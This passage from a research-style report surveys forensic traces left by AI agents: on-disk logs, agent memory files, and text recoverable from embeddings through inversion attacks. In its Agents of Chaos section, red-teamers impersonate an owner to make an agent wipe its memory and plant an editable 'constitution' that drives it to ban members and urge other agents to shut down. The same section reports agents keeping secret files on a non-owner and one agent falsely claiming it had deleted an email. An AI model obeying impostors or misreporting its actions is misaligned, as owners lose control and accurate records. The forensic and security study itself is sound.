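AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of cooperating agents, left far less. Gruber and Hilgert compared their catalogue with a 2024 examination of AutoGen by Walker and colleagues, who found that the agents' conversation existed only in memory while the program ran. Walker's team recovered no structured record of tool calls or delegation. The disk held mainly the developer's own Python scripts, which defined the agents and contained their instructions. Network captures showed encrypted connections to OpenAI.

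An investigator could learn from such a machine what the developer had designed the agents to do and that they had contacted a provider, but hardly anything about what the agents did. Some of the gap may come from the examination itself, because Walker and colleagues followed the traditional division into disk, memory and network evidence and, according to Gruber and Hilgert, didn't consider reasoning or structured action records as categories. Developers can also add their own logging to AutoGen, so another AutoGen system might leave a full record.

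### Programs that run models locally

Programs that run a model on the user's own computer vary in the same way. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) tested three such programs on Windows and Linux by entering ten scripted prompts, shutting the machine down normally and examining the disk.

LM Studio, which has a graphical chat window, kept all ten prompts and all the answers, with times and the name of the model. Ollama kept the prompts typed at its command line, but no answers. LM Studio and Ollama both build on an engine called llama.cpp. When a user included a prompt in the command that started llama.cpp, the operating system's command history contained it. The disk held none of the prompts typed in interactive mode, after the program had started.

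An agent normally reaches a local model through a programming interface rather than a chat window. Ollama's prompt history omits requests made this way, so for an agent that uses Ollama, the scaffold's transcript would usually be the main record, and losing it would be serious. LM Studio keeps a separate history for these requests, which Murtuza describes as covering every request, including those from scripts. The ten-prompt test didn't measure how much an examiner can recover from that history.

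Jeong, Lee and Park (2025), in *LangurTrace*, studied what remains after a user deletes conversations through a program's own menus. They tested several Windows applications with 100 conversations each and deleted half. Their tool, also called LangurTrace, read every conversation they had not deleted. Its results for the deleted half ranged from complete recovery to none.

| Application | Deleted chats recovered | Deleted uploads recovered | Source of the recovered chats |
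|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 50 of 50 | feature not available | a detailed activity log |
| Chatbox | 29 of 50 | 50 of 50 | backup copies of a settings file |
| Msty | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | none |
| LM Studio | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | none |
| GPT4All | 0 of 50 | not reported | none |

None of these programs seems to have kept deleted chats on purpose. Jan's engine logged so much detail that its log contained the conversations, and Chatbox made periodic backups of the file where it stored them. The next update to either program could stop this. The same code handled all fifty deletions in each program, so they are closer to one repeated test than to fifty independent cases.

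Some data may have been recoverable despite the zeros, because Jeong and colleagues searched only for surviving files and records that their tool could read. They didn't examine the automatic snapshots that Windows can keep, or search the unused parts of databases for deleted rows. Msty stores its chats in an SQLite database, where deleted rows can remain until new data replaces them. Murtuza considers deleted LM Studio conversations highly recoverable from unused disk space but gives no count, so neither study establishes how often such recovery works.

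### Coding agents

Coding agents keep some of the most detailed records. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) mapped the files of Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity CLI, all of which leave session records on the user's machine. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's transcripts include everything that passes through a tool, such as file contents and command output. They can also include the standing instructions, the tool definitions and the instruction files that the program loaded. An examiner may therefore get closer to the model's context than was possible with OpenClaw in February.

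The logs can be large. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, had 379 megabytes of Claude Code logs on his machine (Willison, 2025). *Lab Notes*, a forensic examiner's blog post from April 2026, describes a simple request that led the agent to run 97 commands, each recorded with its exact text and output. The post also warns that the logs have no protection against tampering. Anyone with access to the user's account can edit or delete them, so they are worth comparing with other evidence, such as the files the commands supposedly changed.

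By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days. Current versions normally keep transcripts of any age if the user started or most recently continued the session in Claude Desktop or Cowork, two other Anthropic applications. Versions before 2.1.248 deleted those transcripts on the same schedule as the rest. Owners and their employers can change the retention periods, so an examiner should check the settings before drawing conclusions from a missing month of transcripts.

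Claude Code itself deletes old transcripts, so a machine that stays switched off won't lose any this way. With a 30-day limit, though, the command-line transcripts of an agent that had worked continuously for a year before the seizure might cover only the last month.

### The ChatGPT application for Windows

A program that mainly connects the user to a provider's service can leave traces of a different kind. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) used the ChatGPT app to produce documents for a staged crime, then removed it from the computer. The Windows registry, a database of system and program settings, still contained evidence that the app had been installed, even after they switched the machine off. Text from the conversations was also still in RAM after the removal, but the machine had not restarted in between.

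Kankanamge and colleagues also report recovering prompts from the disk image, but don't say how many. They obtained complete conversations with ChatGPT's export function, which requires access to the user's account. On this evidence, an examiner can reliably tell from the disk whether someone had the app, but can be less certain what they used it for.

### Why the software matters more than the model

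Jeong and colleagues conclude that the kinds of trace depend on the application's design and hardly at all on the model. The other examinations support this. LM Studio kept whole conversations, while llama.cpp, which runs models with the same engine, could leave nothing. Claude Code's retention depends on the application in which the user continued the session. A scaffold's developers decide what it saves by default, usually with convenience or debugging in mind.

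An investigator who knows only that a suspect's agent used Claude or Gemini knows very little about what will be on the disk. The scaffold's name, version and settings are far more informative. The model does affect the content of a record by influencing which tools the agent calls, and the provider determines how much of the reasoning is returned. A settings file may also contain the key for the owner's account with a provider. Jeong and colleagues note that this key can support a formal request for data on the provider's servers.

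### Encrypted disks

These recovery figures come from disks the examiners could read. Murtuza assumes that the suspect hasn't encrypted the disk, and Kankanamge and colleagues left encryption out of their study. But many laptops and nearly all current phones encrypt their storage.

Full-disk encryption scrambles everything on the drive with a key. While the drive is unlocked, the computer holds that key in memory, programs read and write files as usual, and an investigator with access to the system can copy the transcripts. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's transcripts are not separately encrypted and that only file permissions protect them. Once the machine is off, the drive is unreadable without the password or a recovery key. This applies equally to LM Studio's complete conversations, OpenClaw's archives of deleted sessions and the remnants in unused space, so it no longer matters which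 product kept more.

An agent that works day and night needs its disk unlocked, because its scaffold is constantly writing to it. Investigators may have their best chance to read the disk while the machine is running, although a locked screen can still keep them out. Cutting the power stops the agent from changing or deleting anything further, but investigators may lose the decryption key. If they leave the machine on while they copy the data, the agent and its routine cleanup may continue to run.

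The key to an encrypted disk may exist elsewhere. An employer often holds recovery keys for its computers, and some operating systems store one in the owner's online account. Many OpenClaw agents run on rented virtual machines, where the hosting company may be able to copy the disk in response to a legal order. If the owner encrypted the data inside the virtual machine, that copy could be as unreadable as a locked laptop's disk.

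Some providers encrypt the model's reasoning before returning it to the scaffold, so that part of the transcript stays unreadable even after the disk is unlocked. An investigator would need the provider's help to read it.

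## Studies of what agents write into their own memory files

An agent's memory files contain only what the agent, or software running on its behalf, selected from its interactions, usually in a sentence or two per item. A few pages of notes are much quicker to read than hundreds of megabytes of logs, and they may still exist after the logs are gone. How useful they are to an investigator depends on how the items were selected and whether the notes are accurate.

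### From conversation to long-term memory

Du describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. In OpenClaw, the agent writes observations in a daily note as it works, and the silent turn before compaction adds to the same note. The "dreaming" job, scheduled by default for three each morning, then selects what to copy into MEMORY.md, the long-term file. The scaffold normally loads that file at the start of later sessions, but the agent has to search for most older daily notes.

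OpenClaw's *Dreaming* explains how the nightly job chooses. It removes duplicates, looks for recurring themes and gives each candidate a score:

score = 0.30 relevance + 0.24 frequency + 0.15 query diversity + 0.15 recency + 0.10 recurrence + 0.06 conceptual richness

Relevance is how well the entry matched the searches that found it. Frequency is how often the entry has appeared, query diversity is the number of different searches that returned it, and recurrence is whether it appeared on several days. Conceptual richness depends on how many topic tags the entry has for its length. Entries that stood out in the earlier steps get a small boost.

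This favours information the agent has needed repeatedly. If a contact mentions a meeting once and the subject never comes up again, the entry would score only 0.51 out of 1 before any boost, even with maximum scores for relevance, recency and conceptual richness. It would probably also fall below the separate minimums for recalls and different searches, however important the meeting was.

A model compares the successful candidates with the existing MEMORY.md and decides which to add, merge or replace. The software, not the model, produces the new text by copying up to about 160 tokens from each source passage. It also adds a reference to the lines of the daily note the passage came from, which an examiner can follow back to a date. By default, one night's rewrite can't remove more than a quarter of the existing entries, but three such nights could remove 58% of them. OpenClaw saves the previous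 version in its database before each rewrite, but it doesn't keep every old version indefinitely.

Consolidation can also remove dates. In one of Du's examples, a user corrects a date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the agent consolidates the corrections into a general rule that the user prefers the day before the month. The rule is all the agent needs, but an investigator who has only the rule can't tell how many corrections led to it or when they happened.

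Unfinished tasks may be stored outside the agent's notes. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, a request for a reminder on Friday becomes a scheduled job. An instruction to mention something when a subject comes up goes into a database table, with its trigger words, an expiry date and any limit on which senders it applies to. An investigator who wants to know what the agent still had to do would need to check the scheduled jobs and this table as well as the notes.

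### What contacts told the agent

OpenClaw gives each indexed passage one of four origins: owner, agent, untrusted or system. The untrusted category includes web pages, tool output and what people other than the owner write in group chats. The nightly job drops untrusted and system candidates before they reach the model, whatever their score. OpenClaw's *Provenance* adds that automatic ingestion skips the transcripts of scheduled jobs, periodic check-ins and subagents.

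These rules protect the agent from hostile text, but they also determine what an investigator will find. If @north_quay asks for a delivery in a group chat, the request will be in the transcript and may be in a daily note, but the nightly job should keep it out of MEMORY.md. If a subagent arranges the delivery, the job skips the subagent's transcript too. The long-term file of an agent with several hundred contacts could therefore be mostly about its owner.

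The agent can still edit MEMORY.md directly during a conversation with a contact. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, OpenClaw then marks the whole file as untrusted, because the turn isn't the owner's, and stops loading it automatically. The file stays on disk, and the agent can open it with a tool. A fact in MEMORY.md is therefore weak evidence that the agent had that fact in its context when it acted. OpenClaw logs the exclusion once per file each time the program runs.

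An earlier release of OpenClaw left consolidation off by default and redacted personal and sensitive content from transcripts before using them. The current release turns consolidation on and doesn't mask secrets in the transcripts it reads, so its notes are more likely to contain a password or an account number. All of this describes how OpenClaw designed its software to work. The studies below examined what memory systems actually wrote, but none tested the current rules.

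### ChatGPT's notes on its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the memories ChatGPT had saved about its users. The researchers recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. The data included each call to the internal tool that saves memories, so the researchers could match a memory to the message that led to it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the users.

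The conversations that produced these memories contained 22,971 user messages, so ChatGPT saved something after about one message in eleven. The rate for all conversations must be lower, because this count excludes conversations in which ChatGPT saved nothing.

Users explicitly asked for only 84 of the 2,050 memories (4%), with phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted. The researchers identified requests by searching for keywords, so they may have missed some that users phrased differently, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

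About 52% of the memories described a state of mind, and 73% of those recorded a wish, preference or goal. Personal data as the GDPR defines it appeared in 28%, and 7% contained data in the law's special categories, most often about health. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information unless the user asked. These percentages are approximate because a model classified the memories. On samples the researchers checked by hand, the model agreed with them 93% of the time about states of mind, but only 74% about personal data.

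The researchers also estimated what ChatGPT had left out. They adapted open models to imitate its memory-writing and ran them on thousands of messages, including many after which ChatGPT had saved nothing. They then compared the two sets of memories using

IG(Y | X) = 1 − the average, over each y in Y, of its highest similarity to any x in X

where IG, or information gain, is how much set Y adds to set X. The imitated memories added about 0.46 to ChatGPT's own, while ChatGPT's added only about 0.1 to the imitated ones. The larger set therefore covered most of what ChatGPT had saved, but much of the larger set had no close match in ChatGPT's memories. The figures measure similarity of meaning, so 0.46 doesn't mean that ChatGPT missed 46% of the facts.

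### How accurate the notes were

The abstract of the same study describes 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what the user had said, but the figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's earlier messages and memories. The share is 47% when a memory is compared only with the message that triggered it. Some of the increase from 47% to 84% is automatic, because a longer text contains more distinct words. A memory can also reuse a person's words and still get the facts wrong.

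In a second, more informative test, Dash and colleagues had a model judge whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Some of the low ratings were undeserved, because the information came from an uploaded file that the judge couldn't access. Others reflected unsupported inferences. For example, when one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved the memory that the user likes Nirvana.

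That may be a mistake, though a harmless one. The same kind of inference could matter in an investigation, for example if a contact asked an agent about a company and the agent noted that the contact had an interest in it.

These were a chatbot's notes about its own user, and an agent's notes about hundreds of outsiders could be more or less accurate. But ChatGPT tended to record lasting goals rather than passing events, which doesn't help anyone trying to establish who did what on a particular day.

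### Six agents in a laboratory

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, came closer to studying an agent with many contacts. In February 2026 they set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine, with email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The agents could change any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. The paper describes daily logs and a long-term memory file in that version of OpenClaw, but does not mention nightly consolidation or origin labels.

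*How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a website with data from the Agents of Chaos project, covers three of the project's agents, Ash, Doug and Mira, over 22 days. They made 707 edits to their text files in 335 sessions, but only 71 of these edits changed MEMORY.md, about one for every five sessions. Ash made 2,489 tool calls on February 1 alone, so most of what the agents did can't have been recorded individually in long-term memory.

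Many of the files had little to do with the agents' contacts. Ash wrote a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook, a social network for agents, and Doug and Mira wrote a long essay on how autonomous agents think. According to the website, no researcher had asked for either. An investigator would have to separate these texts from the notes about people.

The agents did keep notes about people. Ash's long-term file and daily logs contained the names, email addresses and research interests of members of the laboratory. Doug and Mira kept their fullest notes on a researcher who wasn't their owner, because she had asked each of them to remember all their conversations with her. Each agent opened a separate file on her and added to it after every exchange, without telling the owner. Shapira and colleagues were testing whether an outsider could use up the owner's storage, but the episode also shows how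 much a single request can affect what an agent records.

Even so, the researchers found the agents' memory from one session to the next "fairly unreliable".

### How other people changed the notes

One researcher complained that Ash had published their name without permission and demanded that it delete everything. Ash removed the laboratory members' names, addresses and research descriptions from its notes and said the record was gone. But the conversation was still in the current session's context, and Ash acknowledged in a private chat with someone else that it knew the researcher. Ash also offered to use the version-control program Git to show the lines it had removed, so Git must still have held the earlier text at that point. An examiner with the same files could have compared the versions.

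On February 11, another participant changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed that the account number hadn't changed and refused to cooperate in the channel where they had already been talking, but it accepted the impostor as its owner in a new private channel. It then followed the impostor's instructions to delete the contents of its memory files, including records of its dealings with people, and take a new name.

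The Agents of Chaos website lists three complete versions of MEMORY.md from around the time of the attack, one from a week before it and two written ten minutes apart during it. In the last one, the agent is called Amber and the impostor still controls the content. The agent got its old name, Ash, back in a later session, but the website shows no new version of the file from that session. Anyone who relied on the last recorded version would have the wrong name for the agent and might mistake the impostor's instructions for the owner's.

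Agents can also be wrong about their own actions. Ash reported that it had deleted an email containing a secret, but it had only wiped the mail program on its own machine, and its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. Another agent, Flux, mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself for about six minutes. A memory note written during such an error could record a deletion that never happened or a contact who didn't exist.

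### Lost and outdated facts

The LongMemEval benchmark tests how well memory systems keep and find information, using 500 questions about invented conversations that run over several sessions. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, Niksarli and Baheti (2026) tested a memory store they had built on 60 of these questions, ten of each type. They counted a success if one of the first ten passages the store returned contained at least half the words of the correct answer.

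| What the question was about | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Something the user said in one session | 9 |
| A fact that had since changed | 8 |
| Dates and intervals | 5 |
| Facts spread over several sessions | 3 |
| Something the assistant said | 2 |
| A preference the user had only implied | 1 |

With only ten questions per type, eight successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The score for the assistant's statements was low because the store kept only the user's messages. Niksarli and Baheti reasoned that a model can generate its answers again, but an investigator would want to know what the agent actually promised someone.

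Most questions that covered several sessions required a count, such as the number of times the user had gone to a farmers' market. An investigator who wants to know how many times an agent paid a particular person also needs a count, and should make it from the transcripts. The store in this test also had an advantage over ordinary memory files because it saved every user message of at least 20 characters. An agent that selects what to note would lose some facts before any search began.

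Du reports that in MemoryArena, a 2026 benchmark of connected tasks spread over several sessions, agents with an active memory completed more than 80% of the tasks, compared with roughly 45% for agents that relied only on a long context. This shows that memory helps agents complete tasks, but it is weaker evidence that their memory is a useful record of past interactions, because an agent can often finish a task without noting who asked for it.

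Outdated facts cause a different difficulty. If an agent replaces an old address with a new one, its notes are correct, but the investigator may need the old address. Niksarli and Baheti's store handles this by giving each version of a memory two periods:

valid time = [when the fact became true, when it stopped being true)

transaction time = [when the store recorded it, when the store replaced it)

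If a user takes no medication in January and mentions a prescription in March, the store keeps both versions. An investigator could check what the agent's records contained on a given day, which matters when establishing what someone could have known. OpenClaw's preferences file is less helpful, because a new preference replaces the old one. OpenClaw's pages are inconsistent about whether entries in that file include a date, so an examiner would have to check the file.

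### How much compaction loses

The Agentic AI Foundation's guide *Agent memory* calls a compaction summary a "lossy boundary". Du's example of an instruction that disappears after three rounds of summarising illustrates the loss but doesn't measure it.

OpenClaw's settings cap the older history that reaches the summarising model at about 40,000 tokens. If nearly all of a 750,000-token context counts as older history, that is about 5% of it. The share of important facts that survives could be much higher or lower, depending on which passages OpenClaw selects and what the model does with them.

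The note-saving turn before compaction can save some of the rest because it works from a copy of the conversation. But OpenClaw skips this turn if the session isn't allowed to write to the workspace, and compaction goes ahead even if the turn fails. An examiner who has the transcript can measure the loss by comparing the original messages with the summary and that day's note.

### Planted entries

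Someone can also put false or harmful material into an agent's memory on purpose. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, where the researcher could edit it at any time and later added special days with their own rules and a list of banned members. When people told Ash to check the document, it removed members from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with other agents without being asked.

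The memory file contained only the link. An investigator with a copy of the disk would know that the document existed, but not what it said on the day Ash acted. The transcript might show the text if Ash had fetched it with a tool, and GitHub might have earlier versions.

This attack worked, but its success rate can't be calculated from the study. The researchers set out only to establish that such failures were possible. Several of them failed to pass as Ash's owner before one succeeded, and they didn't document every failed attempt. The agents also resisted some attacks completely, including more than 14 variations on a request made to look like system commands.

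### What recorded origins add

Provenance, a record of where each note came from, is a partial defence. OpenClaw stores origin labels in database columns, separately from the text, so a false attribution to the owner in the text doesn't make a note trusted. After a tool returns material from the web, OpenClaw treats everything the agent writes in the rest of that turn as untrusted. When the nightly job merges two tracked entries, OpenClaw keeps the source sessions of both.

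These records could be more useful to an investigator than the note itself. They can show which session a statement came from and when the agent observed it, and the session's transcript may then identify who made the statement.

The current rules would probably have made the attack on Ash harder. Ash saved the link during a conversation with someone other than its owner, so OpenClaw would now mark the memory file as untrusted and stop loading it automatically. Ash might still open the linked document when someone reminded it to. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that its checks aren't guaranteed to stop every attack of this kind.

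The records also have gaps, which OpenClaw documents. Notes the owner typed, direct edits by the agent and older entries may have no source session. For MEMORY.md as a whole, OpenClaw keeps the time and session of only the latest tracked edit, which may not be the one that introduced a false statement. If someone changes the file in an ordinary text editor, OpenClaw detects the mismatch at the next tracked edit but can't identify who made the change.

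### Using the notes in an investigation

An agent's notes matter most when its other records are gone. Claude Code and OpenClaw can both delete transcripts after 30 days, but a line in a memory file can stay for years if nothing replaces it. That line may then be the only remaining trace of an early interaction.

A name in the notes is best treated as a lead. If a transcript from the same period exists, the investigator can look there for the original message, the sender's account number and the date. Without one, the note may be an accurate record, the agent's own inference or something another person planted. It may also come from a different agent, because OpenClaw can import notes from Codex, Claude Code and Hermes. OpenClaw keeps imported notes in a separate folder named after each product, so the investigator can usually recognise them. Saved earlier versions and origin records may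 help narrow down the other possibilities.

The absence of a name from MEMORY.md is much weaker evidence than its presence. An agent could have exchanged hundreds of messages with @north_quay and have nothing about them in the file, because the nightly job discards what outsiders say.

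## Tests of retrieval databases: what embeddings and deleted entries reveal

An agent's retrieval database gives an investigator another copy of text that may have changed or disappeared elsewhere. How hard that copy is to use depends mainly on whether the database still stores the text alongside the embeddings.

### Building and searching the database

The model that computes each passage's embedding is also called an encoder, and the embedding is also called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.

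To search, the scaffold obtains a vector q for the query and compares it with the vector p of each passage, commonly by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. For example, if an agent searches for "When must the harbour delivery arrive?", the encoder might return (0.96, 0.28, 0). These values are invented, and real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

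| Stored passage | Vector | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| The harbour contact wants deliveries before nine. | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | 0.94 |
| The driver uses gate 4. | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | 0.80 |
| The owner is allergic to peanuts. | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.08 |

All these vectors have length 1, so the first similarity is 0.96 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.60 = 0.94. If the scaffold retrieves the two best matches, the delivery time and the gate enter the model's context, but the allergy doesn't.

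### Where the text is still there

In the version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert examined, one SQLite file held the passages as readable text, with their vectors in a separate table. An investigator can open a copy of such a file with ordinary database software and search it for a name, without the encoder or any knowledge of embeddings.

The index can also be out of date. OpenClaw updates it only while running, so if someone deletes a note while the agent is stopped, the index should still contain the old passage until OpenClaw next starts. That is another reason to examine a copy of the disk before running anything on it.

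A record is harder to recover when only its embeddings are available, without the text. This can happen when the owner rents a vector database from another company. As *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes, the owner may send that company only the embeddings. The company's server answers a search with the number of the matching document, and the owner's software looks up the document. An investigator who gets a copy of the hosting company's data would then have only rows of numbers. The same can happen after a deletion, if the database removes the text but leaves the embedding.

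### Turning vectors back into text

Recovering text from its embedding is called embedding inversion. An attack from 2020 could recover 50–70% of a sentence's words, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026). Three years later, Morris and colleagues showed that whole passages were often recoverable word for word. Their method, Vec2Text, looks for

x̂ = the text x that maximises cos(φ(x), e)

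where e is the captured vector and φ is the encoder. Nobody can try every possible text, so a trained model first guesses one from the vector. The method embeds this guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two vectors to correct it. These corrections can continue for 50 rounds, with several candidates in play at once.

The researchers trained Vec2Text on five million Wikipedia passages and their vectors from GTR, an openly available encoder. It then recovered 92% of new 32-token passages exactly, or 41% with only one candidate per round. Another version, for OpenAI's ada-002 encoder, recovered 61% of 32-token passages but only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens. Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated the GTR test with the published model and got 94% (*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, 2025).

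An examiner can check whether a recovered text is exact by embedding it and comparing the result with the captured vector. Two different texts very rarely have the same vector, so if the vectors match, the recovered text is almost certainly the original. Investigators can also use this check without inverting any vectors. If they find a document on a contact's phone, they can embed it with the same encoder and look for a match in the agent's store. They would have to split the document at the same points as the scaffold did, because a few extra words change the vector.

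### Longer passages and newer encoders

Thirty-two tokens is about two lines of text, but OpenClaw's passages can be 400 tokens long. An encoder returns the same number of values for either length, and recovery gets worse as text gets longer. On news articles cut to 128 tokens, Vec2Text scored 51.5 out of 100 for shared words in the original study and 36.4 in the replication by Seputis and colleagues. They also found that an inversion model works best on passages of the length it was trained for, so an examiner might need to train one for the specific store.

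None of these studies tested 400-token passages. Their results suggest that an examiner could probably learn the subject of such a passage but shouldn't expect to recover its wording. The wording of a short note stored in its own file would be easier to recover.

Newer commercial encoders remain vulnerable. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted Vec2Text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which returns 1,536 numbers per passage. They tested it on 800 general instructions to a chatbot and 800 instructions about health, each 60 to 80 characters long. Ignoring capitalization, it recovered 24.5% of the general instructions and 47.4% of the health instructions exactly. The health instructions may have been easier to recover because many share the same form, such as "What are the symptoms of...".

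Higher rates are probably possible, since the researchers allowed only five rounds of correction and one candidate at a time. Training took about two and a half days on five graphics cards, which a well-equipped forensic laboratory could manage.

### Names, numbers and passwords

Text reconstructed from an embedding can get a name wrong even when the subject is right. In one clinical note that Morris and colleagues reconstructed, "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson". An investigator therefore needs to know how often exact details survive, but few studies have measured this.

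Morris and colleagues took clinical notes with invented patient names, cut them to 32 tokens and kept only those that contained a name. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues tested a published Vec2Text model, without further training, on Wikipedia biographies and computer-generated clinical records. Seputis and colleagues used 1,000 leaked passwords at each of three levels of difficulty.

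| Text behind the vectors | Detail | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes of 32 tokens | Patients' full names | 89% |
| 1,000 generated clinical records | Patients' surnames | 50% |
| 1,000 generated clinical records | Doctors' names | 6% |
| 1,000 generated clinical records | Dates of birth and record numbers | 0% |
| 98 Wikipedia biographies | Places | 46% |
| 98 Wikipedia biographies | Personal names | 26% |
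| Easy passwords, OpenAI encoder | Whole password | 36% |
| Hard passwords, OpenAI encoder | Whole password | 4% |

Most of these tests recovered between a quarter and nine tenths of people's names, but only 6% of doctors' names were recovered. The highest rate comes from very short texts and a model trained for that length. Seputis and colleagues recovered no passwords with the GTR encoder. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered almost nothing from 100 real intensive-care notes full of doctors' shorthand. Training the model on medical text and trying more candidates helped considerably, although they report the best score only for the records they retained.

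Inversion seems weakest at recovering numbers. An account number or a date of birth has little meaning for an encoder to represent, and changing one digit may hardly move the vector. None of these studies tested handles such as @north_quay, which are somewhere between a name and a password. An examiner would do better to treat a name recovered by inversion as a lead, like a name in an agent's notes, and to distrust any recovered number.

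Some of the correct names could also be lucky guesses, because a language model tends to fill gaps with plausible names. Chakraborttii and colleagues checked this by feeding their model 200 random vectors. Of the outputs, 42% contained a person's name, but none contained the surname of anyone in their data. They also recovered something identifying from nine of 50 deleted records that mentioned people or places found nowhere else in the store.

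### When the encoder is unknown

Vec2Text needs the encoder that produced the vectors, first to generate millions of training examples and then to check each guess at the text. On a seized machine, the encoder's name will usually be in the scaffold's settings. If it isn't, the length of the vectors narrows the choice, since GTR's vectors have 768 numbers and those from Mistral's encoder have 1,024.

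Later methods need less preparation. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) had a language model write candidate texts and kept whichever came closest to the captured vector. This works with any encoder the examiner can send text to, and it took about 30 seconds for each email from the Enron collection, a public archive of a bankrupt energy company's correspondence, but the results are rougher. From an email about St. Lucie County and a picture making money, the method produced "Congratulations St Lucie printing. yes my picture making the money so exciting now!!!"

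A judge model rated more than 80% of these reconstructions as revealing some information about the original. That is a weak standard, but an investigator might need only a place name and a topic to decide which of several thousand vectors deserve attention.

*ALGEN* (2025) reduces another requirement, the number of texts paired with their vectors, from the 100,000 to five million that earlier methods needed to a few leaked samples. A partly deleted database may supply these pairs itself, because its remaining entries have both text and vector. The reconstruction methods compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) all require either such pairs or access to the encoder.

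*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that translates vectors from an unknown encoder into those of a known one, without access to the unknown encoder or to texts paired with their vectors. Different encoders arrange texts in similar patterns, and the program learns to translate by matching the overall patterns. Other methods can then reconstruct text from the translated vectors. For some pairs of encoders, the reconstructions revealed some information from 80% of 50 Enron emails.

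The method needs many vectors, though. In one test, the program matched 81% of translated vectors to the right text when it had 50,000 vectors from the unknown encoder, but only 1% when it had 10,000. With OpenClaw's settings, each full passage adds 320 new tokens to the text it shares with the previous passage, so 50,000 passages would require about 16 million tokens of text. An agent that indexes only its own notes is unlikely to have that much text.

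*Ghost Vectors* makes the stronger claim that an attacker needn't know which encoder produced the vectors, but the evidence for this is weak. Chakraborttii and colleagues inverted GTR vectors with an inversion model for GTR, then used other encoders to confirm that the reconstructed text resembled the original. When they applied the same model to OpenAI vectors, the text-overlap score was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, a tenth of the score for GTR vectors.

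### Noise and rounding

Some operators add noise (small random numbers) to their vectors to protect the text. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 made searches only 2% worse but reduced Vec2Text's score to 13% of its previous level.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, explain why the noise does so much damage when every answer from the encoder is noisy as well. Vec2Text compares the captured vector with the vector of its own guess, and both now contain separate random errors. For a vector of d numbers and noise of standard deviation σ, the typical size of the combined error is

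√2 · σ · √d

With 768 numbers per vector and σ = 0.01, the error in the difference between two noisy vectors comes to 0.39, compared with 0.28 for a single noisy vector. As the guess improves, the true difference shrinks until it is much smaller than the error, and the method starts adjusting the guess to fit the noise.

They train another model to remove much of the noise before the comparison. On 32-token texts, this raised the similarity score from 0.19 to 0.49, compared with 0.63 for clean vectors. Light noise therefore no longer rules out recovery, at least for short texts. On news items averaging about 61 tokens, even clean vectors scored only 0.10.

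Many databases also round the numbers in their vectors to save space, and studies differ on how much this hinders reconstruction of the text. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding to eight bits lowered Vec2Text's score by between a quarter and two thirds. Chakraborttii and colleagues kept 93% of their score before rounding, perhaps because their reconstructions only loosely resembled the original text to begin with and had little fine detail to lose.

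### Deleted entries in the index

Comparing a query with every vector is slow in a large store, so many databases use an approximate index. The most common type, HNSW, links each vector to some of its nearest neighbours. A search starts at one vector and keeps moving to a neighbour closer to the query. Removing a vector would break the paths that run through it, and repairing them takes time. Databases therefore often mark an entry as deleted and skip it in the results, while the vector stays in the index.

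To test what deletion leaves on disk, Chakraborttii and colleagues put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, and deleted 500 of them with its normal delete command. ChromaDB then returned nothing for the deleted entries. But when they read the index file directly, they recovered all 500 vectors, practically identical to the originals.

The text reconstructed from these vectors was much less complete. It scored 0.207 for overlap with the originals, so an examiner would typically get the topic and some of the words. One pass took about 31 milliseconds per vector, which is fast enough to process a whole store and read only the promising results.

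The HNSW index in FAISS, a search library from Meta, has no delete function, so all its vectors remain unless the developer builds a new index. Weaviate's files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletions, which suggests it kept the vectors, but the researchers couldn't read its file format to check. They didn't test OpenClaw's index, which uses an SQLite extension called sqlite-vec.

A vector marked as deleted disappears when the database cleans up its index or rebuilds it from the remaining entries. Some products do this in batches, so the delay can depend on the settings and on how much the agent writes. Rebuilding doesn't affect earlier copies. Vectors from a backup gave the same score of 0.207, and a backup from before the deletion may also contain the original text, which can be read without inverting the vector.

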